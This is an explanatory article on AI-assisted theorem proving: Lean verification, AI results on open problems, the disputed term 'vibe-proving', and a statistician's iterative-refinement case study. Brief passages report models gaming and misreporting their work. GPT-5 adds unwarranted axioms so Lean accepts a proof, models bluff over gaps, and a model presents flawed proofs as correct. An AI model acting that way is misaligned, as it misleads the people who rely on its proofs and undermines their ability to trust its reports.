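# Proving theorems with language models: iterative refinement, scaffolding, verification and the disputed term "vibe-proving"

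## Proofs, language models and proof assistants

For decades mathematicians have used computers to search for examples, do algebra and work through long lists of cases. Since about 2025 they have also used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce arguments. A person poses a problem, the model drafts a proof, and then the person, a colleague, a second model or a proof assistant (software that checks proofs mechanically) looks for mistakes. Professionals and some amateurs work this way, and a few of them call it "vibe-proving", a label that others dispute. By the end of 2026 such work had settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

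### What counts as a proof

A proof is an argument showing that a statement must be true, given definitions, axioms (statements that mathematicians take as starting points) and results that have already been proved. No amount of evidence alone is enough. For example, the Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Computers have confirmed this for every starting number up to more than 10²⁰, but that isn't a proof, because an untested number could be an exception.

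Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing them as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number and therefore even. This proof doesn't state the rule of arithmetic that lets us factor out the 2, because every reader can supply it. Research papers skip much bigger steps for the same reason, and errors tend to go unnoticed in those steps. A phrase like "it is easy to see" may replace an argument that takes a specialist an hour to work out.

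Mathematicians check written proofs by reading them, and no authority certifies the result. The authors check a proof first, then send it to a journal, whose editor asks one or more specialists, called referees, to read it. Referees often spend months on a paper, but they usually concentrate on the steps that look risky rather than verify every line. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but a referee's questions exposed a gap. Wiles and Richard Taylor needed about a year to get around it, and the proof was published in 1995.

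Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, writes that new papers may contain mistakes, which mathematicians detect after publication when they try to reuse the results. He adds that every field has gaps in its literature that only the experts know about, though he considers the foundations solid. Confidence in a written theorem therefore grows over years, and much of it rests on people who understood the argument well enough to build on it.

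### Language models and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. It produces an answer by repeating that prediction, adding a word or part of a word each time. The prompt is the text a user supplies, such as a problem with a request for a complete proof and a note on approaches that have already failed. The context window is the most text the model can process at once, including the prompt, the earlier conversation and the model's own output. A long mathematical project can outgrow the window, and the user or surrounding software then has to choose which definitions and partial results to carry forward.

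A reasoning model is a language model with extra training on problems that take several steps. It writes out its working before giving an answer, often at great length, and can go back and revise earlier steps. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Developers commonly train these models with rewards. The model attempts a problem, a checker compares its final answer with the known one, and training makes successful kinds of working more likely. This method suits problems with numerical answers better than proofs, because a faulty argument can still reach the correct number, and a proof must be judged on its argument.

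According to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026), one concern in a declaration on AI by mathematicians is that current systems sometimes produce plausible but wrong "proofs" that readers cannot easily tell from correct ones. The mathematicians recommend that researchers disclose their tools and remain responsible for correctness themselves.

An agent is a model running inside software that lets it take actions and use the results. It might work for hours without a person typing each instruction, running a program to test an idea on small cases, reading the output, looking up a paper and trying something else. Agents can also work in groups. In the project described in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI's agents could run code, read from a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. The group that succeeded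 had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant checks formal proofs, which are written in a computer language precise enough for a machine to test every logical step. The standard is much stricter than a journal's. According to Lean's official textbook, every inference and every step of a calculation must be justified by earlier definitions and theorems, down to the axioms. Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most; others include Rocq and Isabelle. Leonardo de Moura, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, started Lean in 2013. Lean is not an AI system, though language models as well as people can write Lean code.

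A simple theorem, adapted from an example in the Lean textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, states that if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true.

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two propositions, p and q, and assumes a proof of "p and q", named h. The claim, "q and p", comes after the last single colon. The second line is the proof. `And.right h` extracts a proof of q from h, and `And.left h` extracts a proof of p. `And.intro` joins two proofs, in the order given, into a proof of an "and" statement. If the two proofs were swapped, the second line would prove "p and q" instead of the claim, and Lean would report an error.

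This is based on an idea that logicians call propositions as types. Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a category of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. It can then check a proof mechanically by confirming that the object has the type the theorem requires.

Longer proofs would be tedious to write this way, so users mostly write tactics, short commands that construct the underlying proof object. Some tactics also run searches. The single tactic `grind` is enough to prove the theorem above. Tactics don't need to be reliable, because the kernel, a small part of Lean, checks every finished proof object. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's internals, defines the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person, a tactic or a language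 model produced it. The kernel itself could contain a bug, which is one reason other programmers have written independent versions of it.

The kernel checks that a proof follows from the axioms, but it cannot check the axioms themselves. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* gives three standard mathematical axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that has at least one. The third makes objects that a mathematician has grouped as equivalent count as equal in the new, grouped collection. Users may declare further axioms, but this is risky because anyone who declares a falsehood as an axiom can then prove that 2 equals 5. The kernel will accept that proof because the conclusion does follow from the declared axioms.

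One such axiom, `sorry`, is in daily use as a placeholder for a proof of any statement. Users building a long proof from the top down write the outline, put `sorry` at every unproved step, confirm that the pieces fit together, and then replace the placeholders one at a time. While any `sorry` remains, the file compiles with a warning. To show this warning, The Lean Language Reference's *Introduction* includes a theorem called `bogus`, which uses `sorry` to "prove" a contradiction.

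The warning is easy to miss when the placeholder is in another proof. Lean's editor puts blue check marks beside a theorem that the kernel has accepted, and according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, these marks appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier result whose proof contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other results, so an unfinished step anywhere in the chain appears as `sorryAx`. An ordinary finished proof should show at most the three standard axioms, and `and_swap` needs none of them.

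Nearly all theorems build on earlier results, and Mathlib, Lean's main library, holds definitions and theorems that any later proof can use. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) explains that once a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one) is in the library, later researchers can use it too, so Lean gets easier and faster to use as more people contribute. In August 2026, by Rothgang's figures, Mathlib contained 135,000 definitions and 285,000 theorems, many of the theorems generated automatically. It had 770 contributors and 60 reviewers, 28 of whom could admit new material. Human review matters even though the kernel has checked every proof. The kernel can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition of, say, "continuous function", but only a person who knows the subject can judge whether the definition matches what mathematicians mean by the term.

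### Finding, writing and checking

News reports often treat three activities as one: finding a proof, writing it up for readers, and checking it. The Navier–Stokes work in 2026 involved all three. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents found an argument that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, about 88 hours after the first agent started. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took another 17 hours to translate the argument into Lean and verify it. OpenAI published a written account alongside the Lean code.

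Any of these can happen without the others. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was checking on a huge scale but followed a proof from the 1990s. The skills can also be very different, as in the Carleson project, which formalised a modern version of a difficult theorem about Fourier series. Rothgang notes that many of its 28 contributors were undergraduates or worked in other fields. They could help because they had a detailed written proof to formalise and Lean checked each piece they submitted.

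An AI system can also search for a formal proof directly. Checking is then part of the search, and a mathematician may have only code to read. Models also commonly return several pages of fluent, unchecked prose in which a wrong step looks just like a right one. Until that text is checked, no one knows whether it contains a proof.

### From olympiad medals to open problems, 2025–2026

In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One was Aristotle, from the startup Harmonic, which won gold using Lean, according to the timeline in *About* by Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. The best result a year earlier had been a silver. Few mathematicians had expected such quick progress, but olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026)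 pointed out, and success at them would not necessarily carry over to research.

The first signs that it might came from the Erdős problems, questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom lists on a public website. Many are obscure, and some had answers that nobody had connected to the list. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, AI tools helped move about 100 of them to "solved" from October 2025 onwards, mostly by finding solutions already in the literature. For comparison, Quanta Magazine counted 111 changes from "open" to "solved" in the twenty months to August 2025, and some of those were also rediscoveries. The early totals are therefore stronger evidence that AI tools can find existing proofs than that they can produce new ones.

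In January 2026, people working with AI produced proofs, with Lean versions, of previously open Erdős problems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that, around the same time, the best publicly available models began to generate valid proofs of minor theorems that working mathematicians could use. According to Lean FRO's timeline, Google DeepMind announced in May that its AlphaProof Nexus system had autonomously proved nine Erdős problems.

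AI then began solving bigger problems. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* mentions two results from before September: an internal OpenAI model solved an Erdős problem from 1946, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge used an Anthropic model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question about polynomials. Raw counts of solved problems still somewhat overstated AI's progress. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom helped select 68 of the more significant Erdős problems, and he estimated that AI had solved only three to five of that calibre by August 2026.

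On September 8, OpenAI announced the result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that mathematicians were confident in the proof so soon because it had been checked in Lean. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog that he did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, 2026). On November 20, Alpöge posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

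## What "vibe-proving" means and why it is disputed

"Vibe-proving" is an informal label for getting proofs by prompting a language model, but the people who use it agree on little else about its meaning. Some mean a mathematician trying out ideas in conversation with a model. Others mean accepting an argument they can't follow, or letting a model rewrite Lean code until Lean stops reporting errors. The label can therefore apply to a specialist who has checked every line of a model's proof or to an amateur who has read none of it.

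### From vibe coding to vibe proving

The word is adapted from "vibe coding", a name that Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, gave to a way of programming in a February 2025 post on X. He told a model what he wanted, accepted every change without reading it, and pasted any error messages back in without comment, which usually fixed them. The idea was to "forget that the code even exists", and Karpathy thought this was fine for throwaway weekend projects. Other people soon used the term for almost any programming with a language model, including professional work. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, kept to the narrower meaning. If a programmer had reviewed, tested and understood all the code a model wrote, he called that using a typing assistant.

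The mathematical version appeared within months. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, used it in August 2025 in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. She wrote that she, like many colleagues, had been tempted to try "vibe proving", which meant chatting with a model as she would with another mathematician and asking whether a technical statement was true. She put the phrase in quotation marks and did not claim to have coined it.

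Users of Lean's online forum also came up with the phrase in September. In a thread there titled *Vibe Proving*, West (2025) asked whether it mattered how a proof was produced, as long as its author understood the final theorem and the code compiled with no placeholders. GPT-5 had just finished a proof for West by making small changes and responding to Lean's error messages. A few days later another user mentioned trying "vibe proofing" in an ordinary chat window, where the model "just made up a load of stuff". Eric Wieser, a Mathlib contributor, pointed out that "vibe-proofing" sounds like protecting Lean against AI-generated code, and suggested "vibe proving" as the proper analogy with vibe coding. West had already noticed the problem and renamed the thread. Nobody there mentioned Riehl's article, so the phrase may well have arisen more than once.

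By November, Riehl was using the term to describe a threat. Buzzard (2025) posted a slide from one of her talks in *Discussion*, another thread on the forum. The slide proposed that mathematicians should not accept AI-generated text as a proof until a proof assistant has checked it. Riehl explained that she wanted to defend the mathematical literature against "vibe proving". Timothy Chow, a mathematician who had listened to the whole talk, thought her main worry was that incorrect mathematics that sounded correct would overwhelm the people who vet new work.

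At the end of that month, Vlad Tenev, a co-founder of Harmonic, used the phrase to advertise the company's Aristotle system. "Vibe proving is here", he wrote, announcing that Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, shared the news on the Lean forum and asked whether it was a big deal. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, replied that the proof was correct but that the problem had turned out to be very easy, about the level of a competition question. Erdős had asked two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Aristotle had found the proof by itself, so Tenev was not using the term to describe a conversation with a model.

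Other writers used the phrase differently. Tagliabue (2025), in *Understanding Vibe Proving*, applied it to getting language models to reason in steps that someone can verify, which is nearly the opposite of Karpathy's advice not to look. Vojdani (2026), in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, a lecture at the University of Tartu, applied it to software verification, which checks whether generated code is correct. In his table of methods, formal verification produces machine-checkable proofs but requires a lot of work to model the program. Language-model agents supply counterexamples and explanations, and their listed weakness is "makes stuff up".

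The phrase reached a general audience in March 2026 through the radio programme Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), although the host said "vibe proofing" on air. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said anyone could do vibe-proving but the result would often be "vibe wrong", so a person still had to check and take responsibility for the answer.

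### A conversation with a model

Vibe-proving, in Riehl's original sense, requires the person to understand the subject well enough to check the model's output. She found that chatbots' answers tended to be right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the edge of current research. Her example concerns idempotents, which are operations that have the same effect whether performed once or twice. Every model she tried treated their theory as working the same way in weak infinite-dimensional categories, which she studies, as in ordinary ones, and specialists know this is false. A reader from another field would have had no reason to question that step. Riehl wrote in Scientific American that she would never trust a model to provide a proof she could not verify herself.

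A conversation of this kind can produce a new theorem. *Early Evidence of Vibe-Proving with Consumer LLMs* (Verbeken, Vagenende and colleagues, 2026) proves a 2024 conjecture by Ran and Teng about row-stochastic matrices, which are square grids of non-negative numbers in which each row adds up to 1. Such a matrix can list the chances of moving between states, and its eigenvalues, which may be complex numbers, describe how the system behaves when the moves are repeated many times. The conjecture specified exactly which non-real eigenvalues can occur in one family of these matrices, based on a cycle of four states.

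The team used seven chat threads with ChatGPT-5.2 and went through four drafts. They report that the model was most useful for finding the overall shape of a proof, and that human experts were still essential for settling the steps its correctness depended on. Their university, VUB, announced the work in *ChatGPT can autonomously provide mathematical proofs*, which defines vibe-proving as using language models to explore and structure high-level theoretical reasoning. "Autonomously" in the headline doesn't fit well with the text below, which says that people were crucial for the final verification and for closing formal gaps. One of the researchers, Andres Algaba, expected human checking to become the bottleneck now that models can draft candidate proofs so quickly.

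This sense of the word is too broad. Litt told Science Friday that he had spent part of a summer learning hyperkähler geometry from OpenAI's o3 model, which he could ask more questions than a human expert would have tolerated. That was the kind of mathematical conversation Riehl described, but he was studying known material. Niels Voss, in the thread that Buzzard started, said that he used language models rather like a search engine for algebraic structures. If the word covers all of these activities, calling a theorem "vibe-proved" tells readers only that a model was involved somewhere.

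### Accepting an argument one does not follow

In Karpathy's sense, "vibe-proving" would mean accepting a model's proof without following the argument or, at the extreme, even understanding the theorem.

Litt gave Science Friday an example of where this leads. In September 2025 he counted the papers on the main mathematics preprint server with "Hodge conjecture" in the title or abstract. The conjecture, from geometry, is another of the Millennium Prize Problems. He found about 12 papers, and as far as he could tell, 11 were nonsense generated by AI tools. His count shows that some people were willing to publish arguments they could not have checked. It isn't an error rate for AI-generated proofs in general, because a famous problem with a large prize attracts people who would never attempt an ordinary research question.

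Such arguments are hard for a novice to reject because the faults look ordinary. Litt observed that models bluff much as students do when they leave out a part of their homework they can't do and hope for full marks. A reader needs to know the subject to tell such a gap from a harmless omission. Riehl said that expert programmers can use vibe coding to work faster, but that novices, among whom she counted herself, may believe they have achieved more than they have. She thought the same was true of proofs.

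A person can also get a correct proof this way. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* describes how Price, the amateur, gave ChatGPT an Erdős problem without knowing what the problem was. The answer looked right to him, so he sent it to Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate he sometimes worked with. Barreto alerted experts, who soon took notice. Price could contribute without understanding the problem's history because he passed the argument to people better able to judge it. In the case of the Hodge papers, if Litt was right about them, the model's answer went straight to publication.

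### Rewriting Lean code until it compiles

The Lean users meant something more specific, in which a model edits a formal proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again until none are left. West argued that the person needs to know only enough Lean and Mathlib for them or somebody else to understand exactly what the final theorem asserts, but that the exercise is meaningless without that understanding. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, similarly would trust a machine to check that a Lean proof is correct, but not that the theorem has been stated correctly.

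Martin Dvořák, who also replied to West, wanted the person to check every definition the theorem depends on and make sure the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The second condition matters in practice, since another participant reported that GPT-5 had a strong tendency to add an axiom to get a proof accepted.

None of this requires the person to follow the argument, though some users do. West, who was new to Lean, wanted to show that a certain function could be differentiated any number of times. West had an intuitive reason for believing it, but didn't want to go through the pedantic steps or search Mathlib for the right results. A more experienced participant, who earned $105 for each problem he formalised for an AI project, Project Numina, had always put a correct written plan of the proof at the top of the file before using GPT-5. He found that the model was more likely to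 fail when it had to do much reasoning beyond the plan. Because he had supplied the argument himself, he could follow the mathematics without reading every line of code.

Whether this matters depends on what the person wants. Ruben Van de Velde told West that the method works for getting Lean to accept a proof, but maybe not for learning. Tyler Josephson, who teaches scientists and engineers, thought many of his students already did a version of it by hand, copying code and error messages back and forth between Lean and a chat window.

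### "Nanny-proving" and other labels

Rye Howard-Stone, a bioinformatician who had been experimenting with coding agents, objected to the word in the same thread because "vibes imply you have no clue" what the model is producing. Howard-Stone proposed "nanny-coding" and "nanny-proving" instead, since the user is babysitting the results. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, had similarly complained in June 2025 that the term "vibe coding" misled people into thinking that engineers just go along with whatever feels right.

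This is a fair description of how West worked. West said that the process definitely needed babysitting, and that the user had to make sure the model never changed the code without first looking at Lean's report on the current state of the proof. But a person can supervise a model without understanding its proof. Howard-Stone was new to Lean, hadn't used much university mathematics for eight years, and asked in the same message how to know for sure that an agent had found the right answer, and whether agents had common ways of evading the task. Someone in that position could watch an agent closely and still be unable to judge its work. The term "nanny-proving" avoids the insult, but it doesn't indicate whether the person follows the argument.

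Other labels also leave out how much the person understands. Scientific American reports that an AI researcher gave Price and Barreto paid ChatGPT subscriptions to encourage their "vibe mathing". The phrase describes their habit of giving open problems to a model, but not how they understood the answers. In *Vibe Reasoning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues use the title phrase for a form of collaboration between people and AI, which they tried on an olympiad problem that autonomous systems had failed to solve. "Human-assisted proof" reverses the older term "computer-assisted proof" and gives the person the supporting role. It describes how the person and the computer divided the work, but the person might understand all of the result or none of it.

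Dividing credit between person and machine is hard in any case, as Chow explained in the thread that Buzzard started. He had served on a committee that gave a prize to a proof of the q-TSPP conjecture, a problem in combinatorics. The proof relied on a notebook for Mathematica, a commercial algebra program, and Chow had to email one of the authors to get a crucial component. He called the proof neither entirely human-generated nor entirely AI-generated. He thought the origin of an argument shouldn't matter once people have vetted it properly.

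### Vergo's Chebyshev repository

The best-documented example of deliberate vibe-proving came from Eric Vergo, who had left a career as a mechanical engineer at Apple to pursue mathematics. Chow had suggested, half-jokingly, collecting plausible but incorrect AI-generated proofs as cautionary tales. On November 15, 2025, Vergo nominated his own project as the first entry, describing it as entirely "vibe-proven" by Riehl's definition.

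The theorem connects Chebyshev polynomials with roots of unity. The nth Chebyshev polynomial, Tₙ, is the polynomial that satisfies Tₙ(cos θ) = cos(nθ) for every angle θ. The nth roots of unity are the complex numbers whose nth power is 1, and they are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. One simple link is that the horizontal coordinate of every nth root of unity is a solution of Tₙ(x) = 1. For n = 4, the roots are 1, i, −1 and −i, with horizontal coordinates 1, 0, −1 and 0, and T₄(x) = 8x⁴ − 8x² + 1 equals 1 at each of these coordinates. Vergo knew before he started that the relationship he wanted to prove was already established.

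Vergo began by having GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, write a short Python script of the basic idea. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then wrote essentially everything else, running for about 100 hours over a week. Vergo prompted it, typed commands that needed his permission and did some minor tidying. The project came to more than 3,000 lines of Lean in 10 files, plus documentation, a blueprint (a plan that splits the proof into small linked steps), a research paper and a website. He also published the complete chat history. He said he had been as careless as possible on purpose and that his goal was to "get all the checkmarks and make it look good".

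Vergo announced that the result was "completely riddled with errors", which puzzled his readers. Alex Meiburg asked whether he meant that the design was terrible, the theorem was misstated or the code didn't build. Vergo answered that it all built and Lean accepted it, but he did not claim that it was a valid proof. He called himself "barely a mathematician" and far from competent with Lean. The proof used objects he had never encountered, and he did not understand some of its statements and techniques.

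Chow replied that if Lean code consistently compiles, a mathematician would recognise only two possible errors. Either the theorem doesn't say what it seems to say, or there is a major bug in Lean or the software it relies on. (A leftover placeholder or an added axiom would show up under `#print axioms`.) Vergo clarified that the errors he had in mind were in the other files, such as broken links and improper citations. He saw no reason to suspect a bug in Lean. He didn't think the theorem was misstated either, but he was "genuinely unsure", because such mistakes are hard to catch and some of the mathematics was new to him.

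As a conversation, the project fails Riehl's condition because Vergo could not check the answers he was getting. It succeeded in making code compile, but it did not meet West's condition that somebody should understand exactly what the final theorem asserts. It fully fits only one sense of "vibe-proving", which is accepting an argument that one doesn't follow. That is not evidence against the proof itself. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, thought the example left no doubt that AI systems could already produce repositories of correct, though perhaps not interesting, mathematics.

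Someone else could supply what Vergo lacked without reading 3,000 lines. Morrison proposed that projects like Vergo's should "not count" unless they put the statement of the main theorem in its own file, depending only on Mathlib, and the finished proof in a second file. A mathematician could then read the short first file and rely on Lean to check the proof. This works when Mathlib already contains the definitions the statement needs, as Morrison believed it did here.

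Vergo was deliberately careless, so his project shows what was possible in late 2025, not how people usually worked. He estimated that the project would have taken him many months without language models, and he expected others to find such time savings irresistible. He had once thought Lean would naturally be protected from low-quality AI output, but the project made him less confident, because reviewers might one day face 10 or even 1,000 such submissions a day.

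### Authors who check every line

At the other extreme, some mathematicians take a proof from a model and check it themselves. In December 2025 Johannes Schmitt described one such project in the thread Buzzard had started. GPT-5 had found a proof for an open problem about descendant invariants, which are numbers attached to a space that classifies curves. Schmitt and several colleagues checked all the mathematical results and published the model's proof with an AI-assisted formalisation of a significant part of it.

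Schmitt and Vergo both got their proofs from a language model and used AI to write Lean, but only Schmitt could vouch for the argument. Defining "vibe-proving" by a proof's origin would make both men vibe-provers, even though a reader deciding whether to rely on the work would most want to know about this difference.

Some of the researchers who adopted the word have also published work with more conventional wording. Brecht Verbeken and Vincent Ginis of the Brussels team worked on a follow-up, *On the Spectral Region of n-Cycle Stochastic Matrices* (2026), which extends the earlier result from cycles of four to cycles of any length. Its declaration on AI is more informative than the term "vibe-proving". According to the declaration, ChatGPT 5.5 helped organise and explain the proof, and GPT-6 Astra helped with rewriting. The authors reviewed the mathematical arguments and took responsibility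 for the content.

It is also not always clear what counts as checking a proof. Jason Rute, another participant in the forum discussion, asked about a person who rewrites a model's proof in their own words and *thinks* they understand it. He expected a continuum with no clear line, from talking ideas through with a model to having it produce a long and seemingly novel proof. An argument that is trivial to an expert may also look miraculous to a mathematician from another field, who then can't tell how much scrutiny it needs. Riehl thought much depended on how long the argument was and how easy it looked in retrospect. She could imagine everyone being happy with an ordinary written proof of a simple lemma.

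### Which sense is worth keeping

Of the three senses, only accepting a proof without following its argument is precise enough to be useful. It matches what Karpathy originally meant by vibe coding, and mathematicians have no other short name for it. "Talking to a model" and "working in a loop with Lean" already describe the other two senses more clearly.

This sense can also be tested by asking whether the person can explain why each step of the argument follows from what came before. Vergo said he could not. The Project Numina contributor, who wrote out a correct plan before the model produced any code, could explain the argument even if he had never looked at some of the Lean. West falls in between, with an intuition about why the theorem was true but only a partial understanding of the code that proved it. The test doesn't settle every case, but it is still much better than using one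 word for all of them equally.

The answer can change, because it describes a person's relation to a proof at a particular time. No person had worked out the argument before Aristotle solved its version of Erdős problem 124. About three hours after the forum discussion began, Bloom could direct people to a short plain-language explanation by a user of his website. Anyone who understood it was no longer taking the proof on trust, even though the Lean code had not changed.

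Used this way, the word also does not imply that a proof is wrong. Vergo's theorem had passed Lean's check and the Hodge papers had apparently passed none, but the people behind both had accepted arguments they could not follow. A reader who hears that someone vibe-proved a theorem still needs to find out what checked the proof and whether anyone who knows the subject has read the theorem's statement. By the same standard, Verbeken and colleagues were not vibe-proving, despite their title, because experts on the team worked through the critical steps before publication.

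## Iterative refinement: drafting, criticising and repairing a written proof

Verbeken and colleagues describe their method as a cycle of generating a proof, refereeing it and repairing it. Other mathematicians who get written proofs from language models use much the same cycle, called iterative refinement. It resembles the exchange between an author and a journal's referee, but a round can take minutes instead of months.

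### How the loop works

The user chooses a target, such as an inequality to prove or improve, and gives the model the definitions, the known results and any failed approaches. If the model lacks the user's definition of a term, it will probably assume a more common one and can produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The user then asks for a complete draft.

The next task is to find the first step that doesn't follow from what came before. Later steps often depend on it, so they can wait. For example, a draft might include the claim that a function has a largest value on the open interval from 0 to 1 because it is continuous there. The function 1/x is continuous on that interval, yet it grows without limit as x approaches 0. Sending the model this counterexample is more useful than just telling it the step is wrong, because the counterexample shows what the argument is missing.

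The user then asks for a repair. The model might find another reason why the function has a largest value, or a proof that doesn't need one. It might also add the assumption that the function is continuous at 0 and 1 as well, which makes the step valid but means the theorem covers fewer functions. So after a repair, the user has to reread the theorem and everything that depends on the changed step. This continues until the user can justify every step, tries another approach or gives up.

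Some drafts are too vague to criticise. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that Mihalis Dafermos, a Princeton expert on the mathematics of black holes, could not point to a specific flaw in several AI-written papers in his field because they fell so far short of a proof. The user can then ask for more detail, as OpenAI did with some of its answers to First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research questions, after experts had commented on them. The critic can also be a second copy of the model, as in Le Duc and Liberti (2025), who used separate instances of GPT-5 as prover and verifier.

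### A statistics problem, from stuck to solved

Edgar Dobriban, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, gives one of the most detailed accounts of the loop in *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025). The problem concerns estimation from slightly inaccurate data. For example, if every income in a sample is a little off, how accurately can a statistician estimate how common incomes near $50,000 are?

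Dobriban wanted to find the minimax risk, which is the average squared error of the best possible method in the worst case. It depends on the sample size n, the typical size of the inaccuracies, ε, and the smoothness of the true distribution, s, where a larger s means a smoother curve. Mathematicians usually find the minimax risk by proving an upper bound, which shows that some method achieves a certain error, and a lower bound, which shows that no method can do better. The problem is solved when the two bounds agree.

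Dobriban and his co-author, Chao, had started work in 2021 and published bounds in 2023 that did not agree. They understood how the error depends on n, but not how it depends on ε. They didn't know which bound to improve, and simulations hadn't helped much. The table shows the part of the error that comes from the inaccuracies, for data with one measurement per person and ε defined as a root mean square. It leaves out constant factors.

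| | Error from the inaccuracies | If s = 1 and ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, 2023 | ε^(4s/(2s+1)) | 0.0001 |
| Exact rate, 2025 | ε^(4s/(2s+3)) | 0.004 |
| Upper bound, 2023 | ε^(4s/(2s+4)) | 0.01 |

Both of the earlier bounds turned out to need improvement. The final theorem also covers data with any number of measurements per person.

In October 2025 Dobriban began pasting the problem and the existing proof into GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that reasons for longer before answering. His prompts were short. In one, he told the model what he was working on, asked "Can you come up with a better upper bound?" and requested rigorous text that he could paste into the paper. In another, he asked it to improve either bound until the two matched. Each turn took from a few minutes to 25 minutes, and answers without the long reasoning were much less useful. He checked the output himself,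 explained any mistakes to the model and carried on.

A standard way to estimate a density at a point is to centre a narrow bump of width h there and average its height over all the data points. The bump is about 1/h tall, so its slope can reach about 1/h². Dobriban and Chao had used this maximum slope to get an upper bound of about ε/h² on the error caused by the inaccuracies. This bound is too pessimistic because most data points are far from the bump.

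GPT-5 Pro suggested following each point along a straight line from its true position to its observed one and adding up the slopes along the way. This replaces the steepest slope with a kind of average over all the points, about 1/h^(3/2). When h is 0.01, the steepest slope is about 10,000 and the average about 1,000, so the bound on the error becomes ten times smaller. The idea requires an optimal transport map, which matches true positions to observed ones with the least total movement. Dobriban already knew about these maps but had not thought of using one here.

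In Dobriban's transcripts, the model first got this right when he asked it to check a proof from beginning to end and it corrected an earlier, faulty version of the same idea.

To prove a lower bound, which shows that no method can do better, a statistician looks for two distributions that differ as much as possible at the chosen point but are close enough that the inaccuracies could turn one into the other. Nobody could then tell them apart from the data. Dobriban therefore needed a good estimate of how much movement it takes to add a small bump to a distribution.

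The model found that a lemma in the draft gave the squared cost of this movement as proportional to the bump's height, when it should be proportional to the height squared. Small bumps therefore have a lower cost than the draft assumed, so the two distributions can differ more, and the lower bound rises. To prove the corrected scaling, the model proposed the Benamou–Brenier formulation, which treats the change from one distribution to the other as a fluid flow. Any valid flow gives an upper bound on the minimum cost, so it is enough to construct one.

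The proof in the extract Dobriban printed also has a slip. The cost of the flow at each point is v²ρ, where ρ is the density and v the velocity. The model had set v = −G/ρ, where G describes how much has to flow past each point, so the cost should be G²/ρ, but the model wrote G². Its final bound then had the factor 2c instead of 2/c, where c is a minimum value for the density near the bump. The lemma in its final form has the correct factor. A reader could easily miss this slip because the overall strategy is right and the surrounding lines look routine.

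### The errors Dobriban caught

The most time-consuming errors that Dobriban describes concerned missing conditions. The model cited a textbook for the existence of the optimal transport map, but the textbook's results covered only Euclidean distance, and his theorem allowed other distances. When he pointed this out, the model suggested a chapter of another book that was far more general and hard to apply. After more searching with AI help, he found what he needed in a 1996 paper by Gangbo and McCann. The lower bound had a similar problem. The model couldn't find a suitable reference after several attempts, and Dobriban eventually looked up Brenier's original paper, which covered his case.

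The hardest part was a gap in the proof of the upper bound. The averaging argument works only if the data points do not bunch up too much as they move from their true positions to their observed ones. The model again cited a result for Euclidean distance, and repeated requests for a more general proof failed. Dobriban then sketched a proof himself, based on how much the transport map can compress a small region, and the model completed it. He thought several times that they were stuck.

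The model almost always presented its proof as correct, whether or not it was. When Dobriban reported a mistake, it typically returned a longer and more complicated fix, and this could happen many times. The project took hundreds of queries. For some claims, he could not tell whether another round would help and had to judge when to give up.

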